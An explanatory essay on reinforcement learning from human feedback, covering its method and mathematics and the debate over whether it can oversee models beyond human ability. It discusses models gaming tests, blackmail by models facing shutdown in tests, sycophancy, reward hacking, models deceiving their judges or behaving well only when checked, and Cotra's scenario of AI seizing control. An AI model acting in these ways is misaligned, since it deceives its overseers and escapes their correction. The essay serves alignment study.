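# Relying on human feedback to make AI models reliable and safe

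## How human feedback trains a model, and what is disputed

Human feedback consists of people's judgements of a model's outputs, which developers use to train the model. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they would prefer, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. OpenAI built ChatGPT this way in 2022, and Meta, Anthropic and NVIDIA have used the method since, as Lambert recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Hardly anyone doubts that RLHF changes how models behave, but people disagree about whether it is the right foundation for making AI systems safe, and whether it still works once those systems do things that people cannot check.

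Developers need some such method because pretraining, a language model's first stage of training, gives it a great deal of knowledge but leaves it poor at answering questions. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with pretraining only, which received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governorship of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

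### From comparisons to a reward

The modern method dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They worked with Atari games and simulated robots, and they wanted to train behaviour that a person can recognise but may be unable to demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a robot's backflip. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward, so every attempt needs a reward. These systems trained for hundreds or thousands of hours, too long for people to score every attempt. The researchers instead showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a second network to predict the answers. That network then supplied the reward. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to train the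 backflip.

Five years later OpenAI applied the idea to its language model GPT-3 and produced a family of models called InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022):

1. Contractors, about 40 in all, write good answers to prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produces between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a contractor ranks them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI did this for about 33,000 prompts.
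3. A copy of the language model, altered to output a single number instead of text, trains on the pairs until the answers that people preferred tend to get the higher numbers. This is the reward model.
4. The original model answers some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person scores anything at this stage. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs.
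5. Contractors compare the new model's answers with those of older models, on prompts from customers whose data played no part in the training.
6. Answers from the improved model go back to the contractors for new comparisons, and the cycle starts again at the second step.

The reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

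$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Scores of 103 and 102 also give 73%, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

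Training uses the formula to infer scores from recorded choices. Each pair has a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. When A scores 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. The total never reaches zero, because people's choices are inconsistent. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

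In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well a reward model's scores predict people's choices. The scores of a model trained on judgements of helpfulness followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely. But a reward model can predict people's choices accurately and still give high scores to false answers. The researchers did not expect their raters to check facts much, and the raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work. In one test, the reward model scored a fluent but inaccurate account of American presidential elections much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance. The researchers had written the inaccurate answer, so it was unlike anything in the training data, which may explain why the error was so large. Still, a model trained on the choices of raters who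 reward fluent writing would be expected to err in this direction.

### The penalty for drifting

Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, and a high score is only a prediction of human approval. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the standard form the policy trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right)$$

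Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π is the policy, and π_start is the model before reinforcement learning. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy differs from the starting model. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the natural logarithm of π(y|x)/π_start(y|x). If the policy gives an answer ten times as often as the starting model did, this logarithm is 2.3, so when the developer sets β to 0.1, the answer's score falls by 0.23. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the starting model to increase its reward.

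Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer. The reward model learned from an early model's answers, so it has to extrapolate when scoring very different ones, and a policy can earn reward by exploiting the resulting errors (reward hacking). The penalty limits all drift alike, whether it comes from real improvements or exploited errors.

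Fresh comparisons address that more directly. As *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, the reward model's first training data consist mostly of low-scoring answers, so it can stop reflecting human preferences on the kinds of answers the improved policy now gives. Labeling these new answers corrects the problem but takes money and time. Christiano and colleagues had already found that feedback gathered during training stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks, using 22,000 new comparisons. Their raters clearly preferred the result, though the raters themselves had probably improved over the project. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two full rounds of the cycle on a single task, building towers to order. InstructGPT, the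 most famous example of the cycle, barely repeated it, because most of its comparisons came from models trained only on example answers.

### Whose judgement counts as human feedback

RLHF counts as human feedback because people's comparisons train the reward model, which then produces every score the policy receives during reinforcement learning. With AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge makes the comparisons or gives the scores. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early case in which OpenAI used classifiers built from GPT-4 to check whether GPT-4's outputs broke a set of rules written by people. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead of a human or AI judge, such as a unit test for a program or the known answer to a sum. These checks cost little and are hard to pass through flattery, but they work only where someone can write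 one. Most leading developers now combine these signals.

People's judgements also differ by who gives them. Annotator feedback comes from paid raters who follow instructions, and user feedback comes from ordinary users, for instance through a thumbs-up button. InstructGPT's contractors judged answers to prompts written mostly by other people, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could misread what the user wanted. Users know what they meant, but nobody has asked them to weigh accuracy or harm to others, or screened them for skill at judging either. User reactions can still reveal problems that tests miss. Some of OpenAI's customers found InstructGPT less creative than the raw models, which OpenAI had not noticed when running the model on public benchmarks.

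"Human in the loop" can also have a wider meaning. People write the principles that a model should follow, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec. They also design tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which an examiner tries to provoke bad behaviour. People also read transcripts of what models do. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper who now works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that present methods depend on people being able to read and understand the outputs. The same essay reports that Claude, Anthropic's own model, already does most of the transcript reading. A developer can therefore truthfully claim that people remain in the loop even if very few of them compare answers, so it helps to ask what those people do.

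### Two meanings of "at scale"

People who say that human feedback "does not scale" may have either of two problems in mind.

One constraint is quantity, because training needs more judgements than people can supply or developers can pay for. OpenAI used about 20,000 hours of human feedback to train InstructGPT. Dong, Xiong and colleagues, in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), found that continuous human feedback was usually out of reach for open-source groups, and trained a preference model on public data sets to stand in for people. Lambert puts the data budgets that such groups cannot afford at $100,000 to $1 million. This constraint is economic. The reward model was invented to ease it, and AI feedback eases it further.

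The other problem is that some work is too difficult for people to judge, however many of them a developer hires. OpenAI's examples are finding every flaw in a large codebase or in a scientific paper. If forty contractors all overlook the same subtle flaw, four thousand similar contractors will probably overlook it too, and the reward model will learn to give the flawed work a high score. An AI judge helps here only if it catches what people miss and people have grounds to trust it when they can't confirm what it found. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising a model on tasks that its supervisors can't reliably judge unaided. Evidence that a cheap AI judge matches human raters on everyday questions suggests that AI can help supply enough feedback, but it is almost no evidence that AI can judge work that is too difficult for people.

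### Three claims

Much of the argument about human feedback runs together three claims of very different strength:

- Human feedback improves present models.
- It is the best available route to safe models.
- It will suffice for tasks that people cannot check.

The first has wide support, including from people who worry a great deal about the third. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, said in his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that no law requires developers to use RLHF, but that one who went without it would be at a commercial disadvantage. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for readers inside Anthropic, grants that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", in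 that they mostly act as people intend. Leike reports that simple interventions, including worked examples, reinforcement learning prompts and machine-made data for the reward model, reduced one worrying class of behaviour to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. That class includes blackmail by models facing shutdown in tests. These results are evidence that later-stage training in general works, but human comparisons account for only part of the improvement.

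OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, which Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published in August 2022, addresses the second and third claims. It comes close to the second by calling RLHF the company's main technique for aligning its deployed models and a core building block for the methods it hoped to use later. On the third, OpenAI wrote that it did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the method assumes that people can accurately evaluate the work. Where they cannot, models might learn to produce answers that evaluators want to hear.

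The plan therefore had two further parts. OpenAI would train AI systems to help people evaluate, chiefly through recursive reward modelling, with debate between AI systems as another candidate. Then it would train AI systems to do alignment research, betting that such research is much easier to evaluate than to produce. OpenAI itself said that RLHF alone cannot align a superhuman system, so that argument is not an objection to the plan. A critic has to show that assisted evaluation also fails, or that evaluating alignment research is nearly as hard as producing it. OpenAI also worried that the least capable model that could help with the research might already be too dangerous to use.

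In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems within four years by building a trustworthy automated researcher of human-level ability. Leike still has that aim. By 2026 he was more optimistic than ever, but his list of unsolved problems still included how to supervise models whose actions people no longer understand. His team had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear test of success, and had made little progress.

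OpenAI has moved away from the second claim. Its current safety statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, says that no single intervention is probably the solution, and describes layers of defence, each meant to catch what the others miss. It mentions RLHF in passing, and says that grounding a model in deeper principles should protect it against imperfections in human feedback. On the third claim, OpenAI believes that greater intelligence can help to align superintelligence, but adds that this is "not yet proven". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects to the underlying premise that AI will remain a tool people direct and that people can be kept in the loop by design.

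The company adopts part of that objection in its newest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November 2026, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the essay warns that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding, and proposes that the first capability threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. In 2022 the plan was to extend human judgement to cover whatever the models could do, and the newer proposal would also limit the models to what people can still oversee.

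Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that alignment was still difficult and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

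## The arguments for iterating on human feedback and the arguments that it cannot scale

Supporters of iterating on human feedback think each round produces better models and better tools for judging the next ones, so people can gradually work up to making systems far beyond human ability safe. Critics think the rounds will stop correcting the worst errors before people get that far. Almost nobody claims that having people compare answers will be enough to make such systems safe.

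### Recognising what nobody can specify

The oldest argument for human feedback, and the one behind the 2017 backflip experiment, is that people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano calls training on such judgements, perhaps made with help from AI, the simplest plausible kind of alignment strategy, and contrasts it with attempts to specify human values formally.

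But people can only judge what they see. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a robotic hand being trained to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of reaching for it, and the raters could not tell the difference because they saw flat images of a three-dimensional scene. A second camera angle would probably have solved this particular problem.

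Comparisons can also mislead when raters notice a benefit only some of the time. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value one kind of action, A, at 1. They value another kind, B, at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and value it at 0. They therefore prefer A in 60% of comparisons, and a reward model that learns from those comparisons will rank A higher, even though the raters value B at 4 on average.

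So the argument is a good reason to prefer human judgement to a hand-written formula, but it doesn't show that people can recognise good behaviour in every field where they might want to use a model.

### When judging is easier than producing

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that people can often supervise work they could not do themselves, because evaluating something is usually easier than generating it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose between phones they could never build. A programmer may search for a bug for days, but can confirm it quickly if someone points to the faulty line and an input that makes it fail. Leike concludes that people can supervise models on tasks beyond their own ability, at first alone and later with AI systems that point out flaws. He thinks alignment research is one of those tasks.

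He also grants that there are exceptions. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a given scribble is your signature. It matters whether the tasks people care about are exceptions too, and two cases show how much the answer can vary.

Factorisation is a clear example of the principle. To find the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime number in order, you would fail 22 times before you reached 83. If someone tells you that the factors are 83 and 97, you can check with one multiplication. For a well-chosen number with 600 digits, ordinary computers cannot find the factors in a practical amount of time by any publicly known method, but they can multiply the factors together in a fraction of a second. Leike compares his principle to the relation between P, the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer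 scientists believe that NP is larger, though nobody has proved it.

Checking a factorisation also settles whether it is correct, so you need not trust whoever found the factors or understand how they did it. But the check is mechanical and can serve as a verifiable reward, so training a model to factor numbers needs no human feedback. Factorisation is therefore weak support for relying on human judges, even though it is the clearest example of Leike's principle.

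Suppose a model drafts a thirty-year plan for a country's pensions. A careful reader can catch sums that do not add up or a law the plan ignores. But whether the plan is good depends on birth rates, wages and what future governments do, and nobody can run the thirty years twice to compare. In the talk, Leike said he did not know whether anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good.

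John Wentworth uses leaded petrol to show what can go wrong in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), an essay to which much of this debate responds. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people showed only after decades of widespread use. A laboratory test of the fuel would have missed it. Someone judging a long-term plan is in a similar position and will tend to reward the plan that sounds most convincing. They can ask for short-term predictions or look at countries that tried something similar, but this evidence arrives slowly and only partly settles the matter.

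Judging a pension plan may still be easier than writing a good one, which would make Leike's principle true here. But that wouldn't be enough for oversight, which needs reliable judgements, because the easier task can still be too hard to do reliably.

An AI assistant that points out flaws can help people reject bad work, but people learn much less when it finds nothing. The assistant can prove that a program has a bug by giving an input on which the program fails, but there is usually no such short proof that a program has no bugs.

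Alignment research is harder to check than a factorisation but easier to check than an answer to a question about pensions. Some of its results come from experiments that other people can repeat. But Leike told AXRP in 2023 that alignment was still vague and confusing, and that experts disagreed a good deal about which directions were promising. He offered this as a reason to automate the work, since better choices of direction would be valuable. It is also a reason to doubt that experts can judge the work, because if they disagree persistently about what is worth doing, some of them must be judging badly.

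### Gradual change and visible failures

Another argument for iterating is that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures will do limited damage, and developers can find and fix them before building the next one. They then don't have to get alignment right at the first attempt. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work: "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects no new model to give anyone a decisive advantage, because training one takes so much capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth.

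Leike takes a similar view in *Alignment is not solved*. Several models from early 2025 cheated on tests or deceived people, and he wrote an anxious internal memo about them at Anthropic. Later models did much better in the company's audits. He also warns that AI systems have begun to automate AI research, which could speed up progress and leave little time to fix problems.

Slow progress helps only if developers can see the failures, though, and Wentworth thinks that RLHF makes them harder to see. His argument runs as follows:

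1. Overseers overlook some problems, and they overlook certain kinds systematically.
2. RLHF rewards outputs in which overseers see no problem.
3. An output can meet that standard because it has no problem, or because it has one that overseers overlook.
4. Training therefore removes visible problems and selects for hidden ones, so developers lose the warnings that they need in order to iterate.

Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods for this reason. He adds that the model doesn't have to be clever for this to happen, because rewarding what looks good to overseers favors hidden problems in any system whose overseers have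 blind spots.

Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure and overseers can notice 90 of them. The argument's milder claim is that if training removes all 90, only the ten that overseers can't notice remain. Developers have then lost their warning signs, but they have a far better model, and repair leaves hidden faults behind in every field of engineering. The much stronger claim is that training turns some visible failures into hidden ones, as in the executive's scheme. If that happened to 30 of the 90, the model would end up with 40 hidden failures, up from ten. The case against RLHF depends heavily on how often this happens, which Wentworth doesn't estimate.

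Christiano replies that developers can still train models without RLHF and study their problems while they are visible. He adds that if developers didn't have RLHF, they would cover up the same symptoms with cruder methods. He also proposes training a model with a weak overseer and having a stronger one check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its judge. This experiment could measure how often visible failures become hidden ones, but only for failures that the stronger overseer can see, and there may be no stronger overseer for the most capable models.

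*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) accepts most of Wentworth's worries but not his certainty. The author imagines a moderately powerful AI system, trained to accept correction, whose makers monitor it with near paranoia. He puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what people are aiming for. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The numbers are guesses. The author agrees that building a superintelligence this way would be reckless, but argues that nobody has shown the attempt to be hopeless.

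The exchange beneath that essay is about how much good behaviour in tests shows. The author compares the AI to a student of algebra. If the student solves unfamiliar equations with no device to cheat with and no teacher's face to read, each solution is evidence that the student understands. A critic answers that a model can learn to produce reports that sound like honest self-examination without examining itself, because the training rewards only the reports. The comparison works better for skills than for motives, because a student cannot solve equations by pretending, whereas a model that recognises a test could behave well only until the test ends.

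### Work beyond the judge's knowledge

Closer attention cannot expose every hidden failure, because some work lies beyond what the judge knows. If a sound design and a flawed one look the same to the judge, the ratings cannot push the model towards the sound one.

Wentworth imagines asking a future model to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works as promised, and people share the plans widely. Nobody thought to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. The model would have answered truthfully, but nothing prompted it to mention the risk.

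Wentworth argues that people could not rely on another AI system to supply the missing question. He compares them to a medieval lord who watches an enemy prepare gunpowder for the first time. One adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ritual lets the enemy see from afar. The lord would need to know a great deal of chemistry to tell which adviser is right, and listening to them argue will not teach him enough. He could try making the powder himself, but he would be following instructions he does not understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

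This argument shows only that feedback cannot separate two designs that look the same to the judge. Other things also shape what a model does. A model trained on thousands of designs that people could check may have learned to design soundly in general, and may go on doing so where nobody can check. Christiano counts the study of this kind of generalisation among the most useful work in the field. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how far models generalise in this way.

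### Pleasing the judges

A capable model might also learn what its judges overlook and exploit it. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that trains a model, Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of task until it can do scientific research on its own. Her argument has three premises: human judges make systematic errors, Alex understands its training and its judges well enough to predict those errors, and training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward. She concludes that training will favour giving the judges what they approve of, even where Alex knows they are mistaken. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

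An honest model and one that merely pleases its judges get the same feedback where the judges are right, but the pleasing model does better where they are wrong. For example, the two models might each answer 1,000 questions and get one point for each answer that the judges believe is correct. If the judges hold false beliefs about ten of the questions, the honest model scores 990 and the pleasing one scores 1,000. If the developer hires better judges, who are wrong about only one question, the scores are 999 and 1,000. Better judges shrink the gap, but the honest model never scores higher, and the two tie only when training contains no errors that a model could exploit.

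Cotra considers several simple remedies, such as more thoughtful judges, clearer instructions, and penalties for lies discovered later. She expects them to eliminate most everyday safety problems, including prejudiced speech and reckless actions like deleting a codebase. But Alex would still be learning to satisfy whoever gives the reward. Better judges would be harder to fool, but Alex would still be rewarded whenever it succeeded in fooling them.

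The premise most open to dispute is that training produces the behaviour with the highest reward. Honesty may be simpler to learn than a detailed theory of what each judge gets wrong, and one point in 1,000 may be too small an advantage to matter. Cotra has heard versions of this reply and is not convinced. She thinks it would be risky to bet that a training method is strong enough to produce a transformative scientist but so weak that it leaves the model honest when deception reliably earns more reward.

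Pretraining offers another reason for hope. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that models now understand human values fairly well from human text, before any feedback begins. That understanding is not enough, because Alex needs it to please its judges. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, makes the stronger claim that models also take on a wide range of humanlike motivations. If so, models may already lean towards honesty when feedback begins, though wanting to please whoever is in charge is a humanlike motivation too.

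Flattering human judges is also much less serious than seizing power. Cotra acknowledges that employees, advertisers and politicians often mislead people without threatening anyone's survival. In her scenario, the danger comes later, when many copies of Alex work in the outside world faster than people can follow, and taking control becomes the surest way to keep the reward high. She examines what would happen if companies raced ahead and took only obvious precautions, without asserting that they will. She also leaves out advanced forms of debate and recursive reward modelling, because in 2022 there was no strong evidence that they could help supervision keep up with models' abilities. If her argument succeeds, it is a reason to work on those methods rather than rely on ordinary human feedback.

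### Aligning a researcher instead of a superintelligence

Leike's answer to problems beyond human judgement is to choose an easier target. In *Alignment is not solved* he argues roughly as follows:

1. If people are capable of working out how to align a superintelligence, an AI researcher of human-level ability is capable of it too.
2. People can read and understand what such a researcher does, because alignment research is their own field.
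3. Models are approaching that level in small steps, so developers can adapt their safeguards as they go.
4. People therefore need to align only the automated researcher, which can then work on superintelligence.

He says this system must be as good at alignment research as its builders, and they must trust it more than themselves to do that research well.

The plan seems to require what Leike's team has struggled with, since automated alignment research is itself a hard task with no clear test of success. He replies that researchers can already measure progress in several parts of the field. In some experiments they measure the performance gap recovered, which is the fraction of the gap between a weak supervisor's result and the best attainable result that a method closes. In others they use automated audits or automated attacks on safeguards. Where no measure exists, he would write a marking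 scheme and refine it until models found it hard to exploit. He says that choosing which ideas to pursue takes up only a small part of his team's time, and that a model that chose ideas badly could compensate by trying many and repeating the most interesting results. These are sensible ways to get useful work out of a flawed system, but a model trained against a marking scheme can learn to exploit it, and automated researchers are meant to solve a larger version of that same problem.

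Daniel Filan, who interviewed Leike for AXRP, asked what would be left for the automated researcher to do once people had made it trustworthy. To be useful, it would need to be creative, able to plan and very good at thinking about misaligned AI, and those abilities are worrying in a system that nobody has aligned yet. Making such a system trustworthy might already solve most of the problem. Leike answered that plenty would remain, because a superintelligence would be faster and far more general, and people would want much stronger assurance before relying on it. The researcher would first work out how to align a somewhat better version of itself, and that version would continue the work.

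He also proposed to divide the research into small tasks, so that no system had to pursue a goal over several years. This would waste some of the models' ability, but an automated researcher used inside a company does not have to compete with other products. Filan doubted that this was compatible with Leike's hope of automating 99.9% of the work, because deciding what to do next seems to require a view of the whole problem.

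The amount of research could also be a problem. In 2026 Leike relied on people being able to read and understand the researcher's work, but in the 2023 interview he said that if AI systems did as much research as millions of people, nobody could look at all of it. Both can be true, because a person may be able to understand any given page without having time to read them all. People would still have to check a sample or let AI systems do most of the reading, and the second option works only if they can trust those systems.

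### Trusting the assistant

*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* describes using AI assistants to help people check new AI systems as a "chicken-and-egg" problem. People would call a new system safe because a safe assistant helped them check it, and they would have checked that assistant with the help of an earlier one, and so on. Like a proof by induction, this reasoning needs a first case that is established independently, and according to the post, nobody has yet built the first safe assistant.

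In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike avoids the circular reasoning by training the first assistant only on tasks that people can judge reliably by themselves. That assistant then helps people judge harder tasks, on which they train the next assistant. But people have evidence that the first assistant behaves well only on work they can check, and they want to use it on work they cannot. Leike raised the possibility that an assistant would learn to tell the two apart and behave well only on work that people could check. He did not know how to prevent this, and called the question of when to trust an assistant a core open problem.

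People can confirm a bug that an AI assistant reports, but if it reports no bugs, they have to rely almost entirely on trust. The circularity objection is therefore much stronger against relying on AI to approve work than against using it to find faults.

The post favours having AI systems do simpler things that people can judge unaided. Developers could then add AI-assisted judgement as an extra check, releasing a system only if both assisted and unaided judges considered it safe. A commenter objects that the danger comes from how capable a model is, whatever job people give it. On that view, anyone who wants to avoid tasks that people cannot evaluate should stop building larger models, since a highly capable model limited to simple work would still be dangerous.

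Even assistants that mean no harm could all make the same mistake. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* points out that science corrects itself because different groups make different errors and criticise one another. If copies of one model both do the research and review it, the reviewers may share the researchers' blind spots. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. Three reviewers whose errors are independent will all miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), while three copies with identical blind spots will all miss it 20% of the time. Leike suggests repeating experiments, which catches accidents but not errors that every copy makes.

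The comment adds that all research involves matters of judgement, including how to organise code, what to plot and which patterns to mention, so people could not pick out the doubtful decisions and check only those. The comment contains no measurements, and real models' errors presumably fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. Casper and colleagues note that human raters' mistakes can be correlated too, and that developers usually evaluate a reward model by the same human approval they used to train it. An error in that approval can then corrupt the training and go undetected in the evaluation.

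### Which problems better RLHF could solve

Casper and colleagues classify 13 problems with RLHF as tractable and 10 as fundamental. A problem is tractable if better methods could reasonably deal with it while the training remained a form of RLHF. RLHF can reduce a fundamental problem but never fully overcome it, so developers must either use something else or compensate with other safety measures.

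| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative raters; raters with harmful views; sabotage by raters; careless mistakes; raters who see only part of the situation; biased collection of data | Tasks too difficult for people to judge; people's openness to being misled; the trade-off between cost and quality; the trade-off between how much a judgement conveys and how easy it is to give |
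| Reward model | The difficulty and cost of evaluating it | The poor fit between one person's values and a reward function; the diversity of people behind a single reward function; wrong lessons from correct data; reward hacking |
| Policy | Unstable training; vulnerability to attack; biases from pretraining; loss of variety in outputs | Failure in new situations despite correct rewards; incentives to seek power |
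| Training the two together | Shifts in the data as the policy changes; the choice of when to collect fresh comparisons | None |

Most of the tractable problems can be addressed with money and care, for example by using a more varied group of raters or more frequent comparisons. But Casper and colleagues call the boundary between tractable problems and fundamental limitations soft, and the difference is one of degree. They count careless mistakes as tractable even though nobody can eliminate them, which is close to how they describe a fundamental limitation.

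Of the ten limitations, the most relevant to scaling are that some tasks are too difficult for people to judge, that models can mislead their judges, and that reward hacking tends to get worse as systems become more capable. Others don't show that RLHF must fail as models improve. A single reward function represents a divided public badly whether the model is weak or strong, any method that uses human labels involves trade-offs between cost and quality, and systems trained in other ways can also fail in new situations.

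Whether the first of these is fundamental depends partly on what counts as RLHF. If an AI assistant helps a person compare two answers, and a reward model learns from the person's choices, the process still has all the parts of RLHF. Leike told AXRP that he saw oversight with AI assistance as a natural continuation of RLHF. Someone could agree with him that unaided people cannot judge difficult tasks and still expect a method developed from RLHF to work.

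In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) accept that feedback from people and from AI has improved language models, but call it "woefully insufficient" for safety. One reason is that a rater comparing answers can only pick the less harmful one, and both may be harmful. Another is that research on accidents in complex systems has found that nobody can make software safe without also considering who uses it, for what purpose and under what rules. This is a strong objection to presenting RLHF as a complete safety method. It has less force against Casper and colleagues, who recommend several layers of protection that fail in different ways, or against OpenAI, which now says much the same.

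### Christiano's defence

In the best-known defence of work on RLHF, Christiano acknowledges that simple versions may prove "totally unworkable", because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate and a model might behave well until it can cause a disaster too fast for anyone to correct. He still defends his decision to develop the method first. He argues that researchers find it hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before they have put basic solutions into practice, and that they learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by predicting its failures. Debate and recursive reward modelling, which he considers plausible for mildly superhuman systems, also use the same machinery, since they learn a reward from judgements that take a lot of effort to obtain.

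Some critics reply that RLHF did harm by making AI more useful and so hastening the race to build it. Christiano guesses that his own work between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days. A commenter on the essay estimates that ChatGPT alone led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credits most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Neither estimate is based on much data. Christiano answers that ChatGPT had such an impact because the public had not realised how good language models already were, and that people would soon have found out anyway.

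He takes more seriously the charge that the whole approach is impractical, which he says would be a powerful argument if true, because most of the benefits would disappear. But he sees three weaknesses in it. Critics have not shown that RLHF cannot be fundamentally improved. Their arguments that models will learn to deceive their overseers despite simple countermeasures make that outcome plausible, but he thinks they cannot raise its probability to 90% rather than 50%. And almost all of the difficulties begin only after models pass human level, though it is unclear how far after. Leike's plan also depends on how far past human level the difficulties begin. If the gap is large, people could get a great deal of alignment research from AI systems whose work they still understand, but if it is small, the feedback would become unreliable at about the time the automated researcher became useful.

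## What mathematics says about optimising a flawed human signal

Wentworth and Cotra both argue that a model trained towards human approval will also learn the mistakes in that approval. For simplified versions of RLHF, researchers can calculate when this happens and how strongly. The same equation shows that training makes a model more sycophantic when raters prefer agreement, but more accurate when they prefer to see errors corrected.

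### How training magnifies a small bias

Sycophancy means endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear when it is false or unwise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask when RLHF increases it. They begin with the standard objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model. If training works perfectly, it produces this policy:

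$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

The formula multiplies the original probability of each answer y by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then divides by the average weight, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β here means stronger optimisation. This β is the reciprocal of the one that set the strength of the penalty in the earlier formula, so a β of 5 here is the same as a penalty weight of 0.2.

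Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. Every agreeing answer earns 0.4 more reward than every correction. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and training multiplies them by $e^{0.4\beta}$. At β = 2 this factor is 2.23, so the odds rise to 0.95 and the model agrees 49% of the time. If corrections earn 0.4 more instead, training divides the odds by the same factor.

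| β | Agreement when agreeing earns 0.4 more | Agreement when correcting earns 0.4 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
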